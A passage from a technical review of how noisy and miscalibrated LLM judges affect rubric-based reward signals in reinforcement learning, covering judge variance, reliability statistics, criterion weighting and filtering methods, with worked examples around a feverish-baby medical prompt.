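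Liu and colleagues had two judges grade every response, which avoids the simplest form of the problem. But they gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident about a response, so the balance between the lenient and the severe judge varied within the group. They also excluded responses on which the two judges' marks were far apart. In four runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judges, this removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher mark to 99.6% of those. If it had been more lenient by the same amount every time, the filter would have removed every response in a run or none. The gap between the judges therefore varied from response to response, and differences in severity that vary this way do affect training.

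In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the response 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The filter keeps the lenient score out of training here, but it also discards the strict judge's correctly low score.

Filtering still raised the score for one pair of judges on HealthBench from 0.307 to 0.347, but the benefit depended heavily on the cut-off. On a smaller set of questions, slightly stricter and slightly looser filters both did worse than no filter.

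Even a single judge may apply a slightly different standard in each call. Ikezogwo and colleagues found that a judge asked to list the errors in generated images could find none in one image and 17 in a nearly identical one. When they computed rewards from these lists, the model got worse early in training. Progress was steadier when they instead had the judge count errors internally and return only scores.

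Another solution is to grade all the responses to a prompt together. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) regraded eight responses to each of 500 prompts four times, and the rewards varied much less across gradings when the judge ranked the responses jointly than when it scored each one separately. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) has several judges rank the whole group and combines the rankings, so the judges don't need a common scale. The disadvantage is that ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. Four responses that deserve 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.20 get evenly spaced rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, unless the judge declares a tie.

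### A new judge during the run

If a provider updates the judge between two groups, GRPO removes any constant change in severity, because it compares responses only within a group. If the update happens partway through a group, the effect is the same as grading that group with two judges. A change in what the judge favours matters in either case, because it changes what the policy is trained to do.

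PPO is more vulnerable to a change of judge because it learns over time how much reward to expect. If a new version of the judge took 0.133 off every reward, the size of the shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, PPO would treat ordinary responses as worse than expected until its estimates caught up. With either algorithm, the average reward would suddenly drop, and a developer could mistake this for a decline in the policy or keep the wrong checkpoint. Regrading some old responses with the new judge would show that the judge had caused the drop.

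These consequences are derived rather than observed. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, keeps its judge frozen because a shifting reward can destabilise training, but it didn't test what happens when the judge changes. Developers who rent a judge from a provider may not be able to keep it frozen. Liu and colleagues had to use a newer DeepSeek model in their later runs because the old one stopped returning the probabilities their method needs.

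## How much of the reward is noise, and which coefficient shows it?

Even a judge whose version stays fixed throughout a run adds noise to the reward, because it can pass a response once and fail the same response the next time. The damage depends on the size of this noise relative to the real differences between responses. Developers can measure this ratio, but several statistics that look suitable measure something else.

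### Where the variance comes from

In generalizability theory, a facet is any condition of the grading that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge model, the wording of its instructions or the run. In a generalizability study (G-study), several judges grade the same responses under several wordings, several times each, and the researcher estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets. A decision study (D-study) then uses these estimates to predict the reliability of other grading designs, including untried ones.

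Kishore's simulated ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 show how this works. The G-study produced these estimates:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between responses | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Severity of judges, of wordings, and of particular judge-wording pairs | 0.139 | 8.6% |
| Judges rank responses differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wordings rank responses differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
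| Judge-wording pairs rank responses differently | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Repeated runs, and anything unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Severity cancels in GRPO when one judge with one wording grades the whole group. The last four rows make up the relative error. With q wordings, m judges and r runs of each combination, it is

relative error = 0.052/q + 0.154/m + 0.072/(q × m) + 0.108/(q × m × r)

A single grading has a relative error of 0.386, so its reliability is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Repeating the run five times shrinks only the last of the four error terms. Using two judges with two wordings each shrinks all four and takes four calls instead of five.

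| Wordings | Judges | Runs | Calls per response | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a D-study on the safety benchmark AILuminate. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single grading. Using five wordings and eight repeated runs cost 120 times as much as a single grading and reduced the error by only another 5%.

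These predictions assume that the developer wants scores that other judges would also give. If only the scores from Kishore's three judges matter, those judges' particular scoring tendencies count as signal, and the reliability of the 12-call design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The first assumption usually suits a training reward better, because the policy should learn to give good answers, and an answer can score highly with three particular models without being good.

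Small G-studies are also imprecise. Zhu simulated 200 studies with three wordings each, in which the true variance between wordings was about 0.18. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a single study could easily miss the effect or estimate it at twice its true size. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven language models on texts by learners of Chinese. The humans' scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

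### What noise does to an update

For repeated verdicts alone, a D-study reduces to a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910. If one verdict has reliability ρ, the average of K verdicts has reliability

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.3, so 30% of the variance in single verdicts is real and 70% is error. Averaging five verdicts leaves the real part at 0.3 and divides the error by five, to 0.14. The reliability of the average is then 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68, the same as 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3).

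In GRPO, an error can give a good response a negative advantage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive how often the advantage has the correct sign. In a simplified version with normally distributed errors and a known group mean, a response one true standard deviation above the mean gets the correct sign with probability

P(correct sign) = Φ(√(ρ_K / (1 − ρ_K)))

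Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the fraction under the root is the ratio of true variance to error variance. For a single verdict the ratio is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, its root is 0.65, and the probability is 74%. For five verdicts the root is 1.46 and the probability is 93%.

| Verdicts averaged | Reliability | Correct sign, 1 SD above the mean | Correct sign, 0.5 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
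| 1 | 0.30 | 74% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 82% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 87% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 93% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 98% | 85% |

In practice, GRPO uses the observed group mean, which includes the response's own error, so a little of that error cancels. For groups of eight responses, Zheng and colleagues' full formula gives 76% for one verdict and 94% for five.

The paper treats its formula as a best case because many responses lie less than one standard deviation from the mean, and real judges' errors include consistent preferences as well as random noise. It also mentions errors shared by responses to the same prompt, but an error common to the whole group would cancel out.

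A rubric with several criteria averages out some noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* shows that if the errors on different criteria are unrelated and equally large, the error variance of the total is the variance for one criterion divided by an effective number of criteria, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For the feverish-baby rubric, the effective number is 10² / (16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 3.3, compared with 4 if all the weights were equal. The real benefit is probably smaller, because errors tend to occur together. In Zhu's data, the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, but it would have been 0.47 if the errors were independent.

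Extra evaluations also stop helping once most of the remaining error is systematic. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5% for a judge that used the probabilities the model assigned to different scores. A single evaluation from this judge matched the average of 16 from a judge that returned only its chosen score, so using the probabilities may reduce noise with less compute than repeating the evaluation.

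### Filtering out unstable criteria

Developers can also drop the criteria on which the judge is least consistent. Yin, Huang and colleagues, most of them in Tencent's Hunyuan AI model group, tested this in *RAR²* in November 2026.

One verdict per reply can't identify such criteria. Suppose a judge grades 16 replies about the feverish baby on two criteria. The first is whether the reply asks the baby's age. Eight replies clearly do and eight don't, and the judge always gets this right. The second is "gives clear and adequate safety advice", on which the judge passes or fails each reply at random, with equal probability. With one verdict per reply, about eight replies pass on each criterion, so the results look alike. With five verdicts per reply, every reply has either five passes or none on the age criterion, but most have two or three on the safety criterion.

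Yin and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical model. Each response has its own probability of passing, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The number of passes in K verdicts then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, with variance

Var(passes) = Kμ(1 − μ)[1 + (K − 1)φ]

Here μ is the average probability of passing, and φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, which is also the reliability of a single verdict. With five verdicts (K = 5) and μ = 0.5, the variance is 1.25 for the coin-tossing judge (φ = 0) and 6.25 for the perfectly consistent one (φ = 1). With one verdict, K − 1 is zero and φ drops out of the formula, so it can't be estimated from the data.

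For each criterion and rollout group, the method calculates the probability that the average of five verdicts has a reliability of at least 0.5, which by the Spearman-Brown formula requires φ to be at least 1/6. If the probability is below 0.55, the filter removes the criterion for every response in the group and rescales the rest. It always keeps criteria worth at least 8 points, positive or negative, and criteria with too little evidence.

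Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HealthBench, on finance and law tasks from PRBench, and on a third set of professional tasks. The judge was gpt-oss-120b. Compared with plain rubric rewards, the filter raised the smaller model's HealthBench score from 46.2 to 49.7 and the larger model's from 69.7 to 74.3. Averaged over all five test sets, the gains were 3.1 and 3.7 points. The plain rewards also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so the gains come from the filter rather than the extra verdicts.

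gpt-oss-120b also graded the final test, which could favour a policy that had learned its tastes. But human experts who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the filtered version in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the plain version in 9. On PRBench they preferred the filtered version by 79 to 18. This is the best evidence that the improvement is real.

The cut-off strongly affects the result. At 0.40 instead of 0.55, the filter removed 1.6% of HealthBench criteria and the smaller model gained only half a point. At 0.70 it removed 25.8%, and the model scored 1.6 points lower than with plain rewards. Removing criteria at random, in the same share as the 0.55 filter, lowered the HealthBench score to 43.1, so the benefit depends on which criteria are removed.

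More than 40% of the criteria in HealthBench training were unstable, but the definition is fairly strict. With five verdicts per response, a criterion counts as unstable if the judge splits four to one on more than about a quarter of the responses. Such a criterion can still separate good responses from bad ones, and the filter keeps it if the differences between responses are large enough. This is why even the 0.70 cut-off removed only about a quarter of the criteria.

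Another result is harder to accept. Yin and colleagues report that the filtered signal matched experts on more than 95% of decisions, compared with 72% to 83% for plain rewards on PRBench. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, plain rewards disagreed with the experts on 27.8% of PRBench decisions, and the filter removed 15.1% of decisions. Even if every removed decision had been wrong, 12.7% would remain wrong, but they report only 1.8% as wrong passes and fails. Filtering alone can't produce that drop. The experts used different labels for the two methods, and the share of decisions they considered inapplicable varied with the judge, so the output they were checking may have influenced them.

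The trained models' scores stopped improving at about five verdicts per criterion. Going from five to seven required 40% more judge calls, changed the scores by at most 0.54 points, and lowered them in three of four cases. These results combine two effects, because more verdicts reduce noise and also help the filter find unstable criteria.

Because judge calls can run in parallel, the method added less than 3% to training time, but five verdicts still require five times as many calls as one. Judging fewer criteria could offset some of the extra calls. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) estimate how informative each criterion is about the current responses and judge the most informative ones first. When they judged only half the criteria during training, their policy met within 0.1 percentage points of the share of criteria met by a fully judged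 policy on four test sets. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they didn't test this approach with repeated verdicts.

### Can developers simply make the judge steadier?

A remedy that takes less compute is greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks its most probable next token instead of sampling. This makes repeated verdicts more consistent, but Yin and colleagues found that it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with sampling at high reasoning effort. Greedy decoding can also hide how close a verdict was. If a judge would pass one reply 55% of the time and another 95% of the time, averaging many sampled verdicts shows the difference, but a greedy judge may pass both every time.

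A better judge model reduces the noise more. Yin and colleagues had three models each grade the same 100 PRBench answers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 76% of the answers the same total every time, Claude Opus 5 gave 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash gave 40%. The typical variation in an answer's total ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 5.4 for DeepSeek.

A judge that always gives the same text the same score may still score another version of it differently. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the order, wording or format but not the plan itself. Gemini 3 Flash, decoding greedily, always gave the same text the same score. But changing only the order in which one plan discussed the travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

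Across three judges grading good and medium plans for eight travellers, rewording caused about 2.6 times as much variance as exact repetition. Breaking the grade into yes-or-no checks didn't necessarily reduce the variance. With Gemini, it was 2.22 for a checklist, 1.57 for one overall mark, and 0.82 for a rubric that scored five qualities on a scale. The checklist probably varied most because a flipped verdict moves the total by the item's full weight.

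Responses in a rollout group differ in order and format, so grading errors caused by these differences affect their advantages. Neither repeated verdicts on the same text nor RAR²'s filter can reveal these errors.

### Why exam grading looked almost free of judge error

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) seems to contradict these results. Lin had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers three times. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2%. The other 4.3% came from judges scoring particular answers differently. Lin concludes that cheap models can grade as reliably as expensive ones if they have a good rubric.

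The 0.2% measures the judges' severity, which GRPO removes. The 4.3% is closer to the error that matters in training, but Lin calculated both figures from the average of three gradings, which removes much of the run-to-run noise. The 95.6% includes differences between questions, which GRPO also removes. Yin and colleagues' 40% is a share of criteria, not of variance, and it counts the disagreements between runs that Lin averaged out.

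The most important difference is probably the answer key. Lin regraded the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric removed. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer where one existed barely changed the intraclass correlation between judges (0.880 before and 0.888 after). Removing the official answers too lowered the correlation to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks.

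Tasks such as the feverish-baby prompt have no official answer, though some criteria include part of one. "Recommends about 150 milliequivalents" gives the judge a specific amount to look for, so it probably behaves like Lin's exam questions. With "Gives clear and adequate safety advice", the judge has to decide what counts as clear and adequate.

In Messing's safety data, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8% of the error variance in the benchmark's average score, and judges' reactions to particular items account for another 16.7%. Averaging over 141 items nearly eliminates the differences between items, while averaging over three judges leaves much of the difference between judges. Lin's figures appear to show the opposite, but they describe scores for individual answers, so the two sets of percentages have different denominators. Neither set gives the share of noise within a rollout group.

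### What KR-20 measures

Repeated verdicts cost money, so a developer may prefer a statistic that needs only one verdict per criterion and no gold labels. The best known is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. For k criteria it is

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the totals)

where p is the share of responses that meet each criterion. The coefficient is high when responses that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others, since the totals then spread out more.

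Zhu tested KR-20 on 180 short answers with ten-item checklists, assembled so that the correct verdict on every item was known. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones, so it did not measure the judge's reliability in this test.

This is because Zhu gave each answer a random selection of the ten items, so the items were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.098. The Spearman-Brown formula, which treats the ten items as repeated measurements, gives 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52. The judge's errors happened to leave the average correlation almost unchanged.

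The close match is partly a coincidence, as Zhu points out. If the judge had made the same kinds of mistakes at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But its mistakes tended to occur in the same answers, which made the items look more closely related and brought the coefficient back up. Errors can therefore move KR-20 in either direction. A low value doesn't necessarily mean the rubric is faulty, since asking a baby's age and recommending fluids are both useful even if they rarely occur together.

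Zhu found similar problems with two statistics for pass marks. The dependability index compares how far true scores and observed scores lie from the pass mark, using average squared distances. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often a response gets the result it would get on all the items that could have been on the checklist, so it counts the choice of items as error. With a pass mark of 5 out of 10, the results were:

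| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (doesn't use the pass mark) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy against gold labels | 0.928 | 1 |

The judge scores higher than a perfect grader on both the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy, so anyone using either statistic to choose between them would pick the judge, even though it makes mistakes.

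None of the three statistics can isolate the judge's errors, because the data contain only one judge with one wording. In generalizability theory, the judge is not a facet that varies, so its errors cannot be separated from the differences between responses and between items. According to Zhu, any claim about the judge needs either gold labels or a grading condition that varies. The next table is based on Zhu's guide to choosing a statistic, with a last row added for the question *RAR²* addresses.

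| Question | Suitable statistic | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels |
| Which mistakes does the judge make, and where? | Rates of wrong passes and wrong fails for each criterion | Gold labels |
| Does the wording of the instructions matter? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings |
| Do the criteria rank responses in a similar way? | KR-20 | One verdict per criterion |
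| Would the result survive a different choice of criteria? | Livingston-Lewis accuracy | One verdict per criterion |
| Do the verdicts separate the responses in a rollout group consistently? | Reliability within the group | Repeated verdicts |

### Why reliability falls when responses become alike

Even a suitable reliability coefficient depends on how much the responses differ. In Zhu's simulation, the coefficient changed with these differences even when the judge's error rate was fixed. A judge with 20% errors could also get almost the same KR-20 as one with 10% errors (0.46 and 0.45) if the responses it graded differed more.

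Lin found the same effect with real judges. On six questions with no published rubric, the intraclass correlation was 0.466, compared with at least 0.94 on the others. The judges disagreed by about 0.08 of full marks on these six questions, no more than on most of the others. But they gave the six answers to each question very similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with at least 0.22 on the others. Without human grades, Lin can't tell whether the answers were that similar or the judges missed the differences.

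Training makes this likely to happen. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on "asks how old the baby is" 10% of the time, at random, whatever the reply. As the policy learns to ask, fewer replies fail the criterion, and the reliability of the verdicts changes as follows:

| Replies that really ask the age | Reliability of one verdict | Reliability of five verdicts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
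| 90% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.26 |

At 95%, the true variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.030 and the error variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the reliability of one verdict is 0.030 / 0.120 = 0.25. The 0.8 is the gap between the judge's pass rates of 90% for replies that ask and 10% for those that don't. The error variance is the same in every row because the judge hasn't changed. By the last row, the reliability of the five-verdict average is below RAR²'s minimum of 0.5, so the filter would tend to drop a criterion it kept earlier in the run.

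The fall in reliability still matters for training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences, including noise. If this criterion were the whole reward and its reliability were 0.25, about three quarters of the variance in the advantages would come from the judge's mistakes.

A developer who sees reliability fall can have the judge regrade a fixed set of responses from early in training. If the judge is as reliable on those as before, the policy's responses have probably become more alike. Averaging more verdicts, or training on prompts where the responses still differ, would then raise reliability without a new judge.

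## Do the weights in a rubric do what they say?

When nearly every response meets a criterion, grades on that criterion become less reliable and have less influence on which response scores highest. Even if the criterion is worth 80 points out of 100, a 20-point criterion can matter almost as much.

### Nominal and effective weights

Psychometricians call the number written in the rubric the nominal weight. The effective weight is the influence the criterion really has on differences between totals. Wang and Stanley reviewed the research on this distinction in 1970, and *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indicators, gives their formula:

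effective weight = Cov(wᵢvᵢ, total) / Var(total)

The covariance measures how much the points from criterion i rise and fall with the total. If the criteria are unrelated, the formula reduces to each criterion's share of the variance. For a yes-or-no criterion with weight w that a fraction p of responses meet, the variance of its points is w²p(1 − p).

Suppose 98% of responses meet a criterion worth 80 points, and 50% meet an unrelated criterion worth 20. The variances are 80² × 0.98 × 0.02 = 125 and 20² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100, so the effective weights are about 56% and 44%. If the pass rate on the 80-point criterion rises to 99%, its effective weight falls to 39%, below the 20-point criterion's 61%.

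A criterion that every response in a group meets has no effect on training, whatever its weight, because GRPO cancels any points that all the responses earn. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict on every response in a group, depending on the model and the dataset.

A criterion's influence also depends on how it correlates with the other criteria. The next table applies the formula to the four replies about the feverish baby, which earned 8, 6, 4 and 2 points.

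| Criterion | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once | 40% | 40% |
| Asks how old the baby is | 30% | 60% |
| Lists warning signs | 20% | −20% |
| Recommends fluids | 10% | 20% |

The replies that ask the baby's age are the same ones that recommend fluids, so these two criteria reinforce each other. The warning-signs criterion has a negative effective weight because the two replies that meet it average 4 points, while the other two average 6. The first two have an average advantage of −0.45, so on balance this group makes the policy less likely to list warning signs, even though listing them earns points. With four replies this may be a coincidence, but it would happen repeatedly if, for example, a length limit left room for either warning signs or other advice but not both.

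*Ratings and rankings* warns against reading effective weights as true shares of variance, because they can be negative. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) shows that even when all the components are on the same scale, one that correlates more strongly with the others contributes more to the total.

### When equal weights are good enough

If nominal weights are a poor guide to influence, a developer might give every criterion one point. In psychology, Wainer argued in 1976 that replacing the best-fitting weights in a prediction formula with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In 1979 Dawes described cases, such as predicting graduate students' grades, in which equally weighted formulas did better than experts' overall judgements. Experts were still needed to choose what to measure and to decide whether higher or lower values were better.

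The argument assumes that the components are on a common scale, that each one points in the right direction, and that they don't pull against each other. The last condition matters most for rubrics. Take four criteria with equal variances, and compare a total that uses weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 with a total that uses equal weights:

| Correlation between each pair of criteria | Correlation between the two totals |
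|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.91 |
| −0.3 | 0.53 |

The choice of weights hardly changes the ranking when responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, but it can change the ranking completely when doing better on one means doing worse on another. In the feverish-baby group, no response both tells the parent to see a doctor and lists warning signs. Equal weights would give responses 1 and 2 the same reward of 0.75, although only response 1 says that a very young baby needs a doctor.

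Wainer and Dawes were also predicting something that could be checked later, such as a student's grades. A rubric total usually has no such outcome to be checked against, because the weights help define a good answer. A developer therefore can't use statistics alone to show that emergency advice deserves four times as many points as advice about fluids.

### How the judge changes the weights

A criterion loses influence if the judge can't tell whether responses meet it, even when the weights are suitable and the responses vary. Fan and colleagues (November 2026) define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. The criterion's real coefficient in the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain.

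Suppose a judge passes 60% of the replies that tell the parent to see a doctor and 10% of those that don't. The gain is the difference between these rates, 0.5, so a weight of 4 works like a weight of 2. If the rates for the criterion on the baby's age are 95% and 5%, the gain is 0.9 and a weight of 3 works like 2.7. The age criterion then counts for more than the doctor criterion, even though the rubric gives it less weight.

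Fan and colleagues mostly studied graded scores, calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability of answering "yes" to its probability of answering "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain was one standard deviation above average therefore counted more than twice as much as one whose gain was one standard deviation below.

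Fan and colleagues tried an obvious repair, rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and it usually lowered accuracy. They rescaled using the correct labels, which a developer would rarely have, yet accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of dataset and scoring method they report for this judge. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

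Rescaling fails because it also enlarges the noise. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and the judge's scores on both have a random error of 4, dividing by the gain leaves errors of 0.2 and 2, so the criterion to which the judge is less sensitive contributes ten times as much noise as the other.

To see when unequal gains do harm, the researchers split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

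difference = base signal + imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference between two replies' scores would be if every criterion had the average gain. The imbalance is the part of the difference that comes from unequal gains, and the residual is everything else. Suppose reply A meets two criteria that reply B misses, with gains of 6 and 5, B meets one that A misses, with a gain of 25, and the scores are simply added up, so there is no residual. The average gain is 12, so the base signal favours A by 12. The imbalance favours B by 26, so B scores 14 points higher despite meeting fewer criteria. In the PointRubric data, the judge's scores correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs when the imbalance favoured the better reply, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

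Fan and colleagues' own method leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any criterion can contribute. For each rollout group, it divides all the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and replaces any score beyond those medians with the nearer one. If the medians are 10 apart, B's lead of 25 shrinks to 10. A keeps its leads of 6 and 5 if the scores behind them lie between the medians, and then wins by 1.

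This clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups on PointRubric from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B as the judge. Replacing Mistral-7B with the larger Qwen3.6-27B, without clipping, raised the share from 75.3% to 84.9%, a much larger gain.

Clipping had a larger effect in training. The researchers trained a small model on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds per method. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 when the scores were converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with clipping. Results varied by less than half a point between seeds. But the comparison didn't include yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric rewards use and which already limit each criterion's contribution.

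Fan and colleagues also tried PointRubric's official importance weights in place of equal ones. Accuracy fell in four of ten settings, stayed the same in two and rose in four. They take this as a sign that importance is an unreliable basis for weights, but the ranking they treat as correct is based only on how many criteria each response meets. Good importance weights should produce a different ranking whenever one serious failure outweighs two small successes.

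### Asking how important each criterion is

Most developers set weights by importance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model labelled each criterion when it wrote the rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues chose a weight for each label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Four optional criteria together therefore outweigh one essential criterion.

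Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives the whole response one mark, did better overall than these weighted sums. They describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and difficult to tune. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a model trained with implicit aggregation scored 35.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge used in training was given only a reference answer, and 23.9% when it was given neither rubric nor reference.

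These results are good evidence that rubrics help, but they reveal little about the weights. Explicit and implicit aggregation also differ in the number of calls, the scale and how the judge reads the criteria, so the weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 may not have caused the difference.

Yang, Pan and colleagues, in *Not All Criteria Matter*, suspected that models are bad at assigning weights to a whole rubric at once. Their October 2026 method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), has a model decide, for every pair of criteria, which matters more for the prompt. They present each pair in both orders and treat the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict.

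Each preference becomes a ratio, for example 2 to 1. Suppose the model puts seeing a doctor above asking the baby's age, and both above fluids. The ratios can't all hold exactly, because 2 × 2 = 4 and the direct comparison of doctor with fluids gives only 2. ICW puts the ratios in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as a compromise. With three criteria, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of each criterion's ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself:

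| Criterion | Ratios | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | 1, 2, 2 | 1.59 | 49% |
| Ask the age | ½, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Recommend fluids | ½, ½, 1 | 0.63 | 20% |

If the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of weights can match all three answers. ICW measures this inconsistency and, when it is too large, has the model reconsider its answers.

Yang and colleagues applied several kinds of weights to the same criteria and verdicts, and measured how often the response people preferred got the higher score. The table shows their results averaged over six benchmarks.

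| How the weights were set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| A model assigns numbers to all criteria at once | 73.2% |
| Importance categories from *Rubrics as Rewards* | 74.5% |
| Lower weights for correlated criteria | 74.7% |
| ICW | 75.7% |

ICW was best on all six benchmarks, though Yang and colleagues chose its ratio and consistency threshold separately for each one, which may have helped it. Equal weights came within three points of the best method, much as Wainer would have predicted. The judge mattered more than the weighting method. Under equal weights, changing the judge from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to GPT-4.1-mini lowered accuracy by about seven points on two of the benchmarks.

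The gains carried over to training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models and compared their answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length. Training with ICW gave win rates 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher than training with equal weights.

A fixed ratio limits how far one criterion can outweigh the others. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a response that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are the only criteria, a ratio of 2 only brings the correct response to a tie. ICW also needs K(K − 1) comparisons for K criteria, or 380 for a rubric of 20, although they need to be made only once per prompt. The model making the comparisons may misjudge which medical requirements are vital. Experts can get this wrong too, as Aich and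 colleagues' ten rubrics with backwards weights suggest.

### Weights that follow the current responses

Weights based on importance stay the same while the policy changes. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes much of the rubric, because many important criteria are either already met by every response or still beyond the policy's ability. Their method, POW3R, shifts weight during training towards the criteria that currently separate the policy's responses, but final evaluation still uses the human weights. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a criterion's signal as the variance of its verdicts within the rollout group, which is highest when half the responses pass.

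POW3R beat ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons across three base models and two datasets, and reached the same level of performance in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. The measures included the share of prompts on which a response met every required criterion, so the faster learning didn't come simply from neglecting requirements on which responses differed little.

A criterion can have high variance without being informative. If a judge passes half the replies at random on a criterion, a rule based only on variance would give that criterion the most weight. The filter in *RAR²* is meant to remove such criteria.

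Another option is to leave the total weight alone and rewrite the criterion. *RuACT* (2026) takes a criterion that every response in a group meets and has a model propose narrower versions of it. It keeps up to three versions that some responses pass and others fail. For instance, if every response lists two warning signs, a narrower criterion might require an explanation of what trouble breathing looks like in a baby. The new criteria split the original's weight, so adding them doesn't give the topic more points.

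### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Yazdani and colleagues go further and drop the points from the reward altogether. Their September 2026 method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam and each verdict as a clue to the response's overall quality. It uses item response theory, the family of models to which the Rasch model belongs. The probability that a response of quality z meets a criterion is

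P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A Rasch model would give every criterion the same discrimination.

Suppose asking the baby's age has a discrimination of 2, recommending fluids has a discrimination of 0.5, and both have a difficulty of 0. A reply asks the age but doesn't recommend fluids. To estimate its quality, the method multiplies the probabilities of these two verdicts by a prior, a bell curve that makes extreme qualities less likely:

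| Possible quality | Prior (relative to its peak) | P(asks age) | P(omits fluids) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
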